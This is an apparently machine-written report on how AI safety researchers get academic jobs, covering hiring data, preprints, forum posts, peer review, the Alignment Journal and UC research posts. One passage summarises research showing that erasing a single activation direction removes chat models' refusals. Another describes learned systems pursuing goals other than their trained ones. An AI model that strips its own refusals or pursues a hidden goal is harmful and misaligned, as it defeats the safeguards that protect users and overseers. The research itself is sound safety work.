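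The researchers started with a hand-collected list of the 5,032 tenured and tenure-track professors who worked at the 205 PhD-granting computing departments in 2011–12. The list records where these people studied and worked, based on their CVs and home pages. The researchers used it to build a hiring network, in which each hire is an arrow from the university that awarded the PhD to the university that gave the person a first assistant professorship.

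The network also provides a measure of prestige, found by ordering the universities so that as few arrows as possible point from a lower-ranked university to a higher-ranked one. Many orders do equally well, so a university's prestige is its average position across them. A university therefore ranks high if other high-ranking universities hire its graduates. The result agrees fairly closely with the *U.S. News & World Report* rankings, although it doesn't use anyone's opinion of the departments.

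The method ranks universities so that as few professors as possible move to a more prestigious one. Under that ranking, 12% of professors got a first job at a university more prestigious than the one that awarded their PhD. If departments ignored prestige, the figure would be far higher under any ranking. The other 88% includes professors who started at the university where they had studied, who made up 6.6% of the main sample.

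To find out what besides prestige mattered, Way and colleagues built a model of the job market. They used the 2,659 professors who had both studied and started their careers at the 205 departments, and for whom they knew the year of the first job. For each year, the model takes the people who were hired and the jobs they filled, and matches them up afresh. It fills the jobs one at a time, with the more prestigious departments tending to choose first. The chance that a department picks a given candidate is proportional to

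1 / (1 + e^(−x·w))

where *x* is a list of facts about the pairing, such as the gap in prestige between the two universities, and *w* is the list of weights that the model gives to those facts. The researchers then adjusted the weights until the simulated jobs came as close as possible to the real ones. A candidate whom the model sends to the 12th-ranked department when the real job was at the tenth counts as a near miss, while one sent to the 90th counts as a large error. A small penalty on the weights keeps the model from relying on facts that barely help.

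The researchers added the facts one by one, each time choosing the one that reduced the error most. They went in this order:

1. the gap in prestige between the PhD university and the hiring university;
2. the candidate's publications;
3. the prestige of the hiring university;
4. whether the candidate had done a postdoc;
5. whether the two universities were in the same region.

The first three variables each improved the model significantly. Gender, which was added last by design, made no significant difference once the others were included. Postdocs and region improved the model only in combination, and only a little. A postdoc seems useful mainly because it gives people time to publish more papers.

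Publications were therefore the second-best predictor of where someone would work. Way and colleagues counted all of each person's publications in DBLP, a large computer science database, up to one year after the person started the job. They adjusted the count for subfield, since some areas publish more than others, but not for quality, so a workshop paper counted as much as a prize-winning one. Accounting for quality might have made publications look more important.

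Still, the people who moved up in prestige had not published much more than those who moved down. The typical difference was about 0.12 standard deviations on the study's adjusted scale, for both men and women. A few more papers will not usually get a graduate of a mid-ranked department hired at a famous one.

The study also implies that new professors had roughly ten papers on average by the end of their first year in the job. The researchers estimated that a woman needed about one more paper than an otherwise identical man to get as good a job, an increase of roughly 10%. But the sample goes back to 1970, and machine learning researchers now publish faster and in larger teams, so a new professor in AI safety today would probably have more than ten.

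The model underestimated how often universities hire their own graduates. In the simulations, 2% of candidates got jobs at the university where they had studied, while in reality more than three times as many did. The model also underestimated how often two universities hire each other's graduates. Way and colleagues suspect that existing social and professional ties explain the difference. If so, candidates without such ties have a further disadvantage that publication counts don't measure.

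A 2022 study in *Nature* by Hunter Wapman and colleagues found the same hierarchy among tenure-track professors in every field at American PhD-granting universities from 2011 to 2020. Of those who had trained in the United States, 80% came from about a fifth of the universities.

Neither study explains why committees favor graduates of prestigious departments. These departments may admit better students or train them better, or committees may trust their reputation. In 2019, Way and three colleagues tested part of this by comparing computer science professors who had similar training but different workplaces, and others who had similar workplaces but different training. The prestige of the current workplace predicted how much people went on to publish, but the prestige of the PhD university did not. That makes a prestigious PhD a poor guide to future productivity, though committees may have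 other reasons to consider it.

All of these studies leave out people without doctorates. Way and colleagues included only professors with a PhD from one of the 205 departments, because they were tracing hires from the place of the PhD to the place of employment. They also had no data on applicants who failed to get a job, so their results can't show what would happen to an applicant with ten strong papers and no PhD. A committee that cares so much about where people studied would be uneasy about someone with no PhD university to compare, but that is only a guess.

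### The job market in 2025 and 2026

The number of people with computing doctorates is growing faster than the number of posts. CRA's yearly survey, which mostly covers PhD-granting departments in the United States and Canada, tracks a fixed group of departments over time. The figures below for computer science doctorates come from 63 academic units and those for professors from 89, so only the direction of change can be compared directly, not the totals.

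| | 2025 | Change since 2024 | Change since 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science doctorates awarded | 1,351 | +16.1% | +50.6% |
| New computer science PhD students | 1,446 | −15.0% | +17.8% |
| Assistant professors | 1,100 | −6.6% | +20.2% |
| Associate professors | 908 | −1.1% | +25.4% |
| Full professors | 1,310 | −5.4% | −0.5% |

According to CRA's *Faculty Growth & Attrition*, 2025 was the first year since at least 2020 in which all three ranks of professor shrank. Departments hope this is temporary and plan to have 11.5% more assistant professors next year, but that depends on budgets they don't control. The number of doctorates should eventually fall too, because fewer students are starting, but CRA doesn't expect this until the early 2030s, too late to help people applying now.

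The departments that answered the survey awarded 2,198 computing doctorates and filled 303 assistant professor posts, or about seven new doctorates per post. This ratio overstates the competition, because most graduates take other jobs. CRA's *Doctoral Programs* shows that 61.7% of graduates from American universities whose first job is known went into industry, and 32.2% into academia. If a third of all new graduates stay in academia, there are still more than two for each post, and they also compete with people who finished earlier and have been doing postdocs since.

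Those earlier graduates get most of these jobs. Of the 218 new assistant professors whose previous position CRA recorded, 38% were recent postdocs, 34% came from other universities, and only 17% came straight from a PhD. That leaves at most 11% from industry. CRA doesn't record how many of that last group had a doctorate, but it notes that people who moved from industry mostly took jobs off the tenure track. Most of the AI safety professors in the sample above also held a job between their PhD and their professorship. Way and colleagues found that 28% of those hired between 2002 and 2011 had done a postdoc at some point, up from under 16% of earlier hires.

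Job adverts were already falling before 2025. In *Analysis of Current and Future Computer Science Needs via Advertised Faculty Searches*, Craig Wills of Worcester Polytechnic Institute counted adverts for 865 tenure-track computer science posts at 423 institutions for 2024 (Wills, 2024), down from close to 1,000 at 437 institutions for 2023 (Wills, 2022). He has used the same method for over a decade, and his counts include colleges that don't award PhDs. Not every advert leads to a hire, so the number of new professors would have been lower in both years.

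Hiring then got worse, at least in the United States. UChicago CS's *University of Chicago PhD Graduates Secure Tenure Track Faculty Positions* describes 2024–25 as one of the hardest years in recent history, with many top departments freezing hiring or changing their priorities halfway through. Gao says that electrical and computer engineering departments often canceled searches in this way one year and didn't advertise the next. Duke, Cornell, Northeastern and UC San Diego were among those that weren't hiring when Gao applied.

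Visa fees may put foreign candidates at a further disadvantage. In October 2025 Computational Complexity warned that universities might have to pay a new $100,000 fee for each H-1B visa, the kind that most foreign professors start on. Departments that can give a new computer scientist the typical several hundred thousand dollars in start-up money can afford the fee, but it gives a department with a tight budget a reason to prefer an American of equal merit. The post recommended that all candidates consider other countries too. Jobs there can also be hard to get. *My experience on the tenure-track job market* describes applications in Canada, Britain and the European Union as well as the United States, but interviews only in the United States.

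Departments still struggle to fill their posts. They tried to hire 388 assistant professors in 2025 and failed in 85 cases. When departments gave CRA their main reason for failing to fill a post of any kind, 46% said that candidates had turned them down, and another 21% said that they had found nobody who met their goals.

The likely explanation is that departments compete for the same few people. Gao estimates that a department typically invites about four candidates to campus for each post, and that many of them are also on other departments' short lists. Gao's rule of thumb is therefore that four campus visits at departments of a similar level should produce about one offer. This assumes that the short lists overlap almost completely, which Gao admits is a strong assumption. But such overlap would explain why a few candidates get several offers while hundreds get none, and why some departments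 hire nobody after their favorites go elsewhere.

### Why meeting the minimum is not enough

In a market like this, the degree requirement eliminates very few serious competitors. Suppose 300 people apply for a post, 280 of them have a PhD or will soon have one, and the department invites four to campus. The requirement removes 20 people, and the committee removes another 276 by comparing papers, letters, fit and pedigree. If the department waived the requirement for one applicant without a PhD, that person would join a group whose members have on average a one in 70 chance of a campus visit.

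Unfilled posts also suggest that the standard for being hired is well above the one in the advert. Departments that found nobody who met their goals had almost certainly received applications from dozens of people with doctorates. They preferred to leave the post empty, perhaps because a tenured professor can stay for 30 years and a disappointing one takes up a place that the department may not get back. The standard can also rise while the advert stays the same, so a candidate who would have been competitive in 2022 can meet the same written conditions today and not get an interview.

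For someone without a doctorate, wording such as York's "or equivalent experience" therefore solves the smaller part of the problem. A PhD usually comes with most of the other things that committees compare: professors who can write letters, a university whose name they recognize, and time to write papers. A researcher at an AI company may well have better papers and more citations than anyone on the short list, but would still need professors who know their work well enough to vouch for it.

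The CVs of the last three or four assistant professors the department hired in the same area are a much better guide to the real standard than the advert. They are usually online, with a date on every paper, so candidates can check them before applying.

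## How do hiring committees weigh arXiv preprints and forum posts?

In computing, a preprint helps a candidate mostly by letting people read and cite new work early. It rarely replaces a peer-reviewed paper. A forum post counts for almost nothing by itself, but it can lead to a paper, a collaborator or a reference letter, which do count. There is less evidence on this than on degrees, because nobody seems to have surveyed computing search committees about preprints or forum writing, and few departments publish a rule on either. Much of this section therefore relies on what researchers say about their own habits and on how reliable peer review is.

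### What researchers say about preprints

For *Everyone Else Does It*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 people who worked on AI, human-computer interaction, or both: eight students (seven of them PhD students), five professors, a postdoc and a software engineer. Nine of the 15 described preprinting as a norm in their community, and 13 mentioned visibility as a reason to preprint. One assistant professor recalled a postdoc advisor in computer science who "preprinted everything".

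Several participants connected preprints with getting a job. A PhD student thought that tenure-track posts had become harder to win, that candidates needed visible work, and that preprints made it easier to spread. An assistant professor had found the wait between a paper's acceptance and its appearance online unacceptable while on the job market. One of that professor's articles took almost two years to appear. Another PhD student, talking about jobs in industry rather than academia, said that employers look at the content of papers still under review and that "even one paper really matters" for a beginner.

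Five participants complained that preprints get little formal recognition in academic evaluations, tenure decisions and grant reviews. One professor with more than 30 years of experience said there was "a lot of garbage on arXiv". Another resented requests to cite preprints that reviewers would have rejected "nine times out of 10".

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was small, leaned toward PhD students and attracted people with strong opinions. A bigger problem for the question of hiring is that the interviewers asked people about their own preprints and their views on publishing, but never about how they had judged a job applicant. The study is therefore weak evidence of what committees do, though it is good evidence of what candidates believe.

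Written policies on preprints mostly come from funders. The US National Institutes of Health has let grant applicants cite them since 2017. In 2021 the Australian Research Council disqualified fellowship applicants who had cited preprints, but it dropped the rule within weeks after researchers protested. Neither policy governs hiring in computer science, though the Australian fellowships pay researchers' salaries.

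In 1999 the Computing Research Association published a memo explaining to deans and promotion committees why a paper at a selective conference deserved as much credit as a journal article. Computer scientists needed this explanation because professors from other fields, who were used to journals, were helping to decide their careers. No body of similar standing seems to have made the same case for preprints, let alone forum posts.

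### What a preprint can do in an application

The least controversial use of a preprint is to show work that is still under review. ICLR, one of the main machine learning conferences, takes submissions in September but announces its decisions in January, after most faculty applications are due, so a candidate's newest paper may still be under review when the committee reads the application. A preprint lets the committee read the paper instead of seeing only its title, and referees can discuss it in their letters.

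Preprints also gather citations. One PhD student described arXiv to Zhou and colleagues as "kind of like an insurance", because authors who need something to cite will cite whatever is already available. Another student's most cited paper was a preprint of a workshop paper, even though the student had also published at prestigious venues. But a preprint posted in October will have hardly any citations by December, so the citations help people who post a year or more before they apply.

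A candidate whose preprint is accepted at a conference should add the conference's name to the arXiv listing. This takes a few minutes and keeps readers from mistaking the paper for an unreviewed one. The professor with 30 years of experience complained that Google Scholar favors the arXiv version, which makes the reviewed one harder to find.

Using a preprint in place of a reviewed paper is much harder. Zhou and colleagues cite an estimate that about 77% of computer science preprints on arXiv eventually appear in a peer-reviewed venue. If that is right, a committee that finds a three-year-old preprint with no venue may reasonably suspect that several conferences rejected it.

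Some preprints are too influential for that suspicion to matter. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which listed practical research problems for the field, never went through a conference, and researchers have cited it thousands of times. Many influential papers from AI companies are also only preprints. A PhD student in the interview study thought company labs couldn't accept their research losing its novelty because of a conference rejection. But people who become professors after writing such a preprint usually have peer-reviewed papers too. Jacob Steinhardt, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, joined the Berkeley faculty with a Stanford PhD and a list of conference papers.

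Departments also have a selfish reason to prefer reviewed papers. CSRankings, a website that many computer science applicants use to compare departments, counts papers at selected conferences and credits them to the author's current university. Hiring a professor with past conference papers may therefore raise a department's ranking, while preprints and forum posts don't count. Some departments have probably noticed this, though they are unlikely to admit to hiring on this basis.

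### What acceptance at a conference proves

Before a conference such as NeurIPS accepts a paper, several reviewers read it over a few weeks, and a more senior researcher reads their reports and recommends accepting it. The reviewers look for errors, check that the claims are new and judge whether they matter, but they don't normally rerun the experiments.

NeurIPS has twice tested how consistent this process is. In 2014 its organizers sent 166 submissions to two separate committees, neither of which knew the other's decision. The results were as follows:

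| | Second committee accepted | Second committee rejected |
|---|---|---|
| First committee accepted | 22 | 22 |
| First committee rejected | 21 | 101 |

The committees disagreed on 43 papers, or 26%. If both had accepted the same number of papers at random, they would have disagreed on about 39%, so the reviewers did better than chance. But the second committee would have rejected half of the papers that the first accepted. The organizers of NeurIPS 2021 repeated the test on 882 papers. The committees disagreed on 23%, and about half of the list of accepted papers would again have changed with other reviewers.

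Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the 2014 conference, later compared reviewers' scores with the papers' citation counts. They found no relationship among accepted papers, but among rejected papers that came out elsewhere, higher scores went with more citations. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that reviewers were good at recognizing weak papers but bad at picking out the strongest ones.

For a hiring committee, one acceptance is therefore modest evidence that a paper is sound, and one rejection means very little. Several acceptances are much better evidence, because luck tends to even out. The same reasoning explains why old preprints look bad. Suppose a paper has an even chance at each conference and the decisions are independent. After three attempts, the chance that at least one conference accepts it is

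1 − (1/2)³ = 87.5%

A good paper that is rejected once will probably be accepted somewhere within a year or two if its authors keep submitting it. Researchers outside universities often don't resubmit, because their employers don't require it. A referee can help a candidate from a company or a nonprofit by explaining this, since the committee may otherwise assume the paper wasn't good enough to publish.

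More recent evidence suggests that reviewing is still patchy. At ICLR 2025, an AI tool checked more than 20,000 reviews for vague, mistaken or rude comments and privately suggested changes to the reviewers. According to the Alignment Journal, a new publication whose editors surveyed such experiments, 27% of the reviewers who received suggestions revised their reviews. In blind comparisons, people preferred the revised version 89% of the time. AAAI, another large AI conference, then added one clearly labeled AI review to each of the 22,977 papers in full review for its 2026 meeting. Survey respondents rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine measures, with one of the largest gaps in finding technical errors. The AI reviews were worse at judging whether a paper was new or important, which is what a hiring committee most wants reviewers to judge.

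Some organizers blame the conference format. In October, the Reinforcement Learning Journal (2026), which publishes the papers of a conference on reinforcement learning (training systems through rewards), replaced its single annual deadline with year-round submissions. The editors explained that when a conference assigns all its reviewers at once, it ends up choosing them for their availability and not necessarily for their expertise.

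Preprints can also weaken peer review. Many conferences hide authors' names from reviewers, but a preprint shows them to anyone who searches for the title. In one study that Zhou and colleagues cite, more than a third of reviewers at two top computer science conferences admitted to looking up their assigned papers online. In another, less confident reviewers tended to give higher scores to papers by well-known authors.

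### More papers, many of them written with AI

NeurIPS received 1,678 submissions in 2014, 9,122 in 2021 and 21,575 in 2025. AI has probably contributed to the recent growth. In *Science* in December 2025, Keigo Kusumegi and colleagues estimated that researchers who started writing with language models went on to post about a third more papers on arXiv. They also found that more complex writing was associated with a better chance of publication among papers written without AI, but a worse chance among AI-assisted papers.

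Peer review has let some bad papers through. In January 2026 GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI text, reported made-up references in about 50 papers that NeurIPS had accepted the year before. Pangram Labs, a competitor, estimated that 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026 were entirely AI-written. Both companies profit from concern about AI text, but anyone can check GPTZero's finding by looking up the references.

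AI systems can do much of the work in many kinds of safety research, from running experiments to drafting the text. One journal, *Mirror*, now publishes interpretability papers produced entirely by language models that study other language models. A committee can therefore learn less from a list of eight papers than it could in 2022 about how hard the candidate worked or how much they understand.

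Committees will probably rely more on evidence that AI can't easily supply, such as a referee's account of who had the idea, or how a candidate handles questions after the job talk. No study has yet measured such a shift. If it happens, it will hurt people from outside academia most, because they usually lack letters from professors.

Fields also disagree about whether using AI is acceptable. ICML 2026 let authors and reviewers choose between two reviewing policies. One banned language models, and the other allowed reviewers to use them to understand papers and polish reviews, but not to judge the work. Oxford Studies in Philosophy of AI and Computing, a new annual volume, does not accept papers written by AI. In a joint statement called IA over AI, more than 30 international relations journals have committed to valuing "human intellectual labour" over AI in what they publish. Someone who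 applies to both computer science and philosophy departments will probably get different reactions to the same disclosure of AI use.

Since October 31, 2025, arXiv's computer science section has taken review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference has reviewed and accepted them. Workshop review doesn't normally qualify. ArXiv said that language models had made such papers quick to write and that hundreds were arriving every month. Ordinary research papers still don't need peer review. But since January 2026, even people with a university email address have needed a personal endorsement from an established author if they have never been an author on an arXiv paper in the field.

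These rules affect AI safety more than most of computer science, because the field produces so many research agendas, surveys of open problems and policy proposals. One PhD student in the interview study, who worked on AI and law, found that conferences wouldn't take three-page policy briefs and posted them on arXiv and a personal blog instead. ArXiv's computer science section would probably refuse those briefs now. The obvious alternative for policy work is SSRN, a preprint server used by legal scholars and social scientists.

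### What a forum post can and cannot do

Many early MATS alumni published their research as LessWrong posts, which hiring committees will have trouble crediting. No editor vouches for a post, and its votes depend on how many people found it interesting, which is a poor guide to whether it is correct. Academic databases mostly don't index forum posts. Many of the professors who vote won't know LessWrong, and those who know it may not like it.

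The organizers of ILIAD, a conference series on mathematical alignment research, described this dislike in *Proceedings of ILIAD*, an April 2025 post about their attempt to publish conference papers. They wrote that some academics find alignment work sloppy and think it reinvents old ideas and ignores earlier literature, while some alignment researchers think academics are slow, obsessed with credentials and unwilling to face the hard problems. The organizers saw "substantial truth" in many of the criticisms on both sides.

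Giving a post a permanent identifier is simple and makes the post easier to cite and harder to lose, but it doesn't show a hiring committee that an expert has checked the argument. Rogue Scholar, an archive for science blogs, gives identifiers to posts from the blogs it accepts. Fenner (September 2026) announced in *Rogue Scholar is launching an Editorial Board* that a board would handle submissions of new blogs and decide when to retract posts or stop archiving blogs.

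Forum posts are better at connecting people. A professor who reads a good one may invite its author to give a talk or work on a paper, and a year later that professor can write a recommendation letter. Researchers use preprints in the same way. One associate professor in the interview study met an incoming PhD student who had read one of the professor's preprints and brought it up in their interview. Posts make these connections faster because the comments show who is interested.

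A strong reputation from forum writing can also lead to a formal role judging academics' papers. Vanessa Kosoy, who published much of an influential mathematical research program on the Alignment Forum, is now one of the eight senior editors of the Alignment Journal, alongside professors from MIT, Stanford and University College London. However, the role is not a university job, and very few forum writers are as well known as Kosoy.

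### From forum post to reviewed paper

The surest way to get academic credit for a post is to turn it into a paper. Andy Arditi and several colleagues did this in about eight months with work that began at MATS. In April 2024 they reported on LessWrong that chat models' refusals depend largely on a single direction in the models' internal activity, and that erasing this direction makes the models comply with harmful requests. They released a preprint with tests on more models in June, and NeurIPS published the paper in December.

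A more theoretical idea took three years to lead to a reviewed paper. In mid-2019 Evan Hubinger and four co-authors published *Risks from Learned Optimization* as a series of Alignment Forum posts and as a preprint. They argued that a trained system might pursue a different goal from the one it was trained on. Other researchers then built small examples of such systems. In one video game, an agent had always found a coin at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the end. ICML published this work in 2022, with David Krueger among the authors. The 2019 paper remains a preprint, but later researchers tested its argument and could list the results as reviewed papers.

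Wei Dai posted updateless decision theory, a proposal about how a rational agent should choose, on LessWrong in 2009. *Communication & Trust*, a paper in the proceedings of ILIAD's 2025 conference, gives conditions under which an agent that follows the theory has no reason to change how it makes decisions. According to the paper's abstract, the first published proofs on that question appeared only in 2025. The paper also draws on ideas about the boundaries of agents that Andrew Critch set out in forum posts in 2022.

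These examples are all successes, and most posts never become papers, but the contrast between them is still useful. The refusal result came from an experiment on well-known models, the kind of work machine learning reviewers know how to assess. Updateless decision theory didn't clearly fit any conference, and its supporters had little reason to write it up for one.

### The Alignment Journal

The Alignment Journal is meant for work of this second kind. In their plan for the journal, its founders argue that existing venues all serve the field poorly. They describe traditional journals as slow and often unfamiliar with alignment research. They say machine learning conferences reward short-term performance gains over understanding and rely on rushed, poorly motivated reviewers. In their view, workshops take good alignment papers but filter them poorly and don't provide a formal publication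 that helps a career. They add that on forums, only the most popular work gets close expert attention, and universities give experts no credit for providing it.

The case is strongest for conceptual and mathematical research. It is weaker for experiments on language models, as the refusal paper shows. The ILIAD organizers themselves said almost all interpretability work already had good venues.

The organizers of the 2024 conference learned from their first attempt how hard reviewing is. About 120 people attended, and the proceedings contained nine papers. The organizers had each author review two other randomly assigned submissions, so people often reviewed work outside their expertise. Publication took more than eight months, which the organizers called "silly".

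For the 2025 conference, called ODYSSEY, they paid for reviews and tried out the "reviewer abstract". This is a short assessment, written by a reviewer and published next to the authors' own summary, that tells readers what the paper contributes and where it is weak. The journal's founders then proposed a more generous version of the payments as a starting point:

| | ODYSSEY, 2025 | Proposal for the journal |
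|---|---|---|
| Standard review | $200 | $100, plus $20 per page |
| Excellent review | $400 | Double the standard rate |
| Early delivery | No bonus | $100 for each week before a four-week deadline |
| Writing the reviewer abstract | $100 | $300 |
| Approximate cost per paper | $850 | $3,000 |

Under the proposal, a standard review of a 20-page paper, delivered a week early, would earn $600. An excellent review of the same paper, delivered two weeks early and with the reviewer abstract, would earn $1,500. The founders consider this reasonable because a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce, including salaries.

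The trial went fairly well, though the organizers described it before they had paid or surveyed the reviewers. Reviewers sent their first reports promptly but were slower to reply once authors had responded, perhaps because the payments did not depend on that stage. Very few authors argued over the reviewer abstracts, though the organizers had worried that they would.

Reviewers are frank in the abstracts. One called the main result of a paper by John Dunbar and Scott Aaronson "a fairly straightforward extension of known results" but still useful. In the abstract for *Communication & Trust*, Daniel Herrmann warned that the theorems rest on strong assumptions and that some readers might find the proofs "anticlimactic". He still recommended the paper to anyone interested in how to evaluate decision theories.

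This may be the journal's most useful feature for a candidate. A professor of databases who has to vote on an alignment researcher can't easily judge the papers, and an acceptance alone gives them little information. A page by a named expert with no obligation to the candidate is closer to the independent letters that committees value. But reviewers may choose not to sign, and an anonymous assessment would carry less weight.

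The journal also plans to give each paper a DOI (a permanent link), get its own serial number, and use identifiers that distinguish researchers with the same name. These standard features help the work count as a publication in databases and on university forms, but they won't make the journal prestigious.

By September 2026 the Alignment Journal had appointed its editors and was inviting selected authors to submit. Its board includes Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT and Tim Rudner of Toronto, and its advisers include Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal this year. Professors who have never heard of the journal may recognize some of these names. MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* on October 22 that anyone could now submit. The journal's home page then listed four papers under review, all of which still needed at least one reviewer. Hardly anyone applying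 for a professorship this winter will have a paper in the journal.

Many alignment researchers will never be able to use it. The editors want claims that would still matter if any particular model or dataset disappeared, such as theorems or precise conceptual arguments. They expect to turn away benchmark papers, capability evaluations that make no theoretical advance, and interpretability papers that only report findings about a model. They are also unlikely to consider AI governance papers for now. These limits rule out much of what fellows at programs such as MATS produce.

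Unlike the ILIAD proceedings, the journal does not let authors publish the same work again elsewhere. A PhD student with a strong theoretical paper therefore has to choose between a new journal whose reviewers will understand it and a famous conference that the whole committee will recognize. For someone about to apply for jobs, the conference is usually the safer choice. The journal does accept substantially expanded versions of conference papers, so a patient author can publish in both.

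The founders list several objections to paying reviewers. Outsiders might see the payments as another way for researchers to pocket charitable money, and editors might favor their friends. Many government employees and foreign students can't accept the money, so the journal plans to let them direct it to a charity. Reviewers might also argue about whether their work was "excellent". The founders say they will change or abandon the scheme if it has bad effects.

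Another worry is AI-written submissions. The Alignment Journal lets authors and reviewers use language models freely, though its editors say that text easily identified as mostly AI-generated tends to be low quality. When a reader asked for a filter, Riedel, one of the two managing editors, replied that the editors expected to reject bad submissions by hand at first and never wanted to publish them. Screening by hand is practical with a few dozen papers but would be much harder with thousands.

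### Is open discussion a better form of review?

Some alignment researchers think the field was right to rely on forums. The founders of the Alignment Forum wrote when they introduced it in 2018 that two decades earlier they might have invested in a conference or journal, but with the internet they preferred a forum because it could offer "much faster and more comprehensive forms of peer-review". Pablo (2022) quotes the passage on the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki.

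The ILIAD organizers set up a journal, but they agree with part of this. Forum comments can arrive within hours, and they come from the people who care most about the topic, whereas an editor has to guess who those people are. Many readers together can find mistakes that three reviewers would miss, and authors can correct a post at any time. The NeurIPS experiments also support the forum's defenders, since they show how much a conference's decision depends on which reviewers a paper happens to get.

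But the best forum discussions are not typical. A popular post may get dozens of careful comments, while a technical one with 40 pages of proofs may get none, and its author can't tell whether readers found it correct or never finished it. A journal editor is supposed to make sure that at least two qualified people read the whole paper. Nobody seems to have compared the two systems by checking how many errors each catches in the same papers.

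Even if forums find more errors, a search committee would struggle to use the result. For each of several hundred applicants, its members would have to read a long comment thread, work out which commenters were experts and decide who had won the argument. A candidate whose best work has survived such discussion needs someone the committee trusts to explain it. The most convincing choice would be a professor who took part and initially disagreed.

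## Which research-scientist and engineering posts are open without a doctorate?

Universities usually require a doctorate for jobs that involve leading research, but many will hire a research engineer who has a bachelor's degree and a few years of experience. There are also junior research posts for people with a bachelor's or master's degree, such as the University of California's Specialist jobs. Specialists start at much lower pay than research scientists, though in principle they can reach the top rank without a PhD. Experienced engineers earn more, with Princeton offering them $125,000 to $140,000, which is more than Berkeley offered in 2025 for an AI safety post that required a PhD. Most of these jobs run for one to three years at a time, and renewal depends on funding.

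### The University of California's three research series

The University of California is a good test case because it publishes its rules and applies them on all ten campuses. It has about 4,861 academic researchers, according to its *RA — Academic Researchers*. They work in four "series", which are ladders of job titles, each with its own pay scales and promotion rules. One series is for people who run public education programs. The other three are for research, and their rules come from the university's personnel manual and its union contract, *Academic Researchers (RA)* (2025), which runs until September 2027.

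The University of California's Professional Researcher series is the closest to a professorship. Its members do independent research at the level the university expects of professors, but they don't teach and can't get tenure. The university's *Professional Research Series* (2003) requires candidates to have a doctorate "or its equivalent" unless the chancellor, who heads the campus, grants an exception. Winning a grant doesn't automatically qualify someone. Assistant researchers normally have eight years to earn promotion, and the university reviews them as rigorously as it reviews professors.

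Project Scientists also need a doctorate, with the same possibility of an exception, but the university expects less independence of them. The University of California's *Project (e.g., Scientist) Series* (2003) describes people who make "significant and creative contributions" to a project, ordinarily under the supervision of a professor or Professional Researcher. They can rise from assistant to associate to full rank without running their own research program. Some campuses give assistants the same eight-year limit, while others let them stay at that rank.

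UC Davis' *Academic Federation Research Titles Comparison Chart* (2013) suggests a starting rank and step for new Project Scientists based on years since the PhD. Those one to three years out start on the lowest steps, and those more than six years out start near the top of the assistant rank or at the associate rank. A person hired by exception has no PhD date to count from, so the lab would have to justify the starting rank as well as the exception.

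The Specialist series is for people who bring a particular skill to a project, such as managing data or writing software. They have a say in how the research is planned and carried out but generally work under a professor or Professional Researcher. This is the only one of the three series that routinely takes people without doctorates. The University of California's *Article 26 Specialist Series* (2025), a chapter of the union contract, sets a different standard for each rank:

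| Specialist rank | Degree | What can replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Junior | Bachelor's | Equivalent research experience |
| Assistant | Master's | A bachelor's and three or more years of research experience |
| Associate | Master's | Five to ten years of experience in the specialization |
| Full | Terminal degree (usually a doctorate) | Ten or more years of experience in the specialization |

Read literally, these rules let someone without a degree start as a Junior Specialist and rise to full Specialist. In place of a degree, a Junior Specialist needs at least four years of research experience, according to UCSF's *Series Comparison* (2025). The assistant rank is the difficult step for people without a degree, because both qualifications the contract suggests for it include one.

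A Junior Specialist can normally stay for two years, or three with a dean's approval, but needs three years of research experience to become an Assistant Specialist without a master's. Someone who starts straight after college could therefore reach the two-year limit a year short of the experience they need, unless the campus counts research they did as a student. Some campuses are less strict. UC Santa Cruz's *Campus Academic Personnel Manual* requires only two years of experience after the bachelor's, and the Davis chart requires one to three.

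Promotion after that is slow. At the normal pace, a Specialist takes 16 years to get from the bottom of the junior rank to the full rank, with two years as a junior, six as an assistant and eight as an associate. The university can promote people faster or hire them directly into a higher rank. Specialists don't need first-author papers to advance, because the university also accepts letters from collaborators and acknowledgments in papers, but it normally expects an Associate Specialist to have contributed to published research. Promotion is never automatic, and the union can't challenge the university's academic judgment through the grievance process.

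For a full Specialist, the highest rank, the 2013 Davis chart is stricter than the contract. Its standard is a PhD and five years' experience, with no substitute. The contract is newer, and UC Santa Barbara tells its departments that it covers union-represented Specialists. But a reviewer who has used a chart like Davis's for ten years may still expect a senior Specialist to have a doctorate.

According to the chart, Specialists who regularly contribute enough to be authors may belong in one of the other two series. This is a problem for Specialists without a PhD, because a better publication record strengthens the case for moving them to a series whose degree requirement they don't meet.

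The contract allows the university to transfer a Specialist to either of the other series within the same lab without an open search. The lab would still have to persuade the chancellor to waive the doctorate, and the university doesn't seem to publish how often chancellors agree. A transfer is still probably the most realistic way to get a waiver, since the professor asking for it has already worked with the person for several years.

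### What Berkeley's adverts ask for

In January 2026 the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a Berkeley research group that works on keeping AI systems under human control, advertised for a scientist to lead AI safety research. UC Berkeley's *Assistant Research Scientist* (2026) offered a one-year appointment at $124,200 to $156,000, with a possible extension. The post is in the Professional Researcher series. Much like a professor who doesn't teach classes, the scientist would set research directions, run several projects, write peer-reviewed papers and mentor PhD students.

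CHAI required a "PhD or equivalent international degree" at the time of application. It preferred computer science, mathematics or statistics but accepted any field. A machine learning researcher with a master's and ten good papers would not have passed the first screening. The timing was also stricter than for UC Irvine's tenure-track AI post, since a student due to graduate in May would not have had the degree by CHAI's February deadline.

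If an advert lists a PhD as a basic qualification, the chancellor's exception is little help to an outside applicant unless the lab planned for the exception when it wrote the advert.

Another Berkeley center, the Center for Responsible Decentralized Intelligence, was hiring for research on the safety of multi-agent systems, in which several AI systems interact. UC Berkeley's *Assistant Project Scientist* (2025) offered $97,000 to $121,800 for a renewable one-year term. The work included reviewing the literature, identifying new risks, and helping to design and test ways to reduce them. The center required a PhD at the time of application and preferred candidates with extensive experience in both AI safety and security, though a good graduate of a research fellowship could probably do much of the work.

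CHAI has also hired at a more junior level. In September 2025 it advertised for someone to help research a book on extinction risk from AI by reading scientific literature, finding historical sources, following current events and checking facts. UC Berkeley's *Assistant Specialist* (2025) required only a bachelor's degree and offered $63,500 to $70,700 for 12 months, with a possible extension. The ideal candidate would have some familiarity with the alignment literature, which people can learn about from online courses and forums. CHAI asked for two referees and made the research statement optional.

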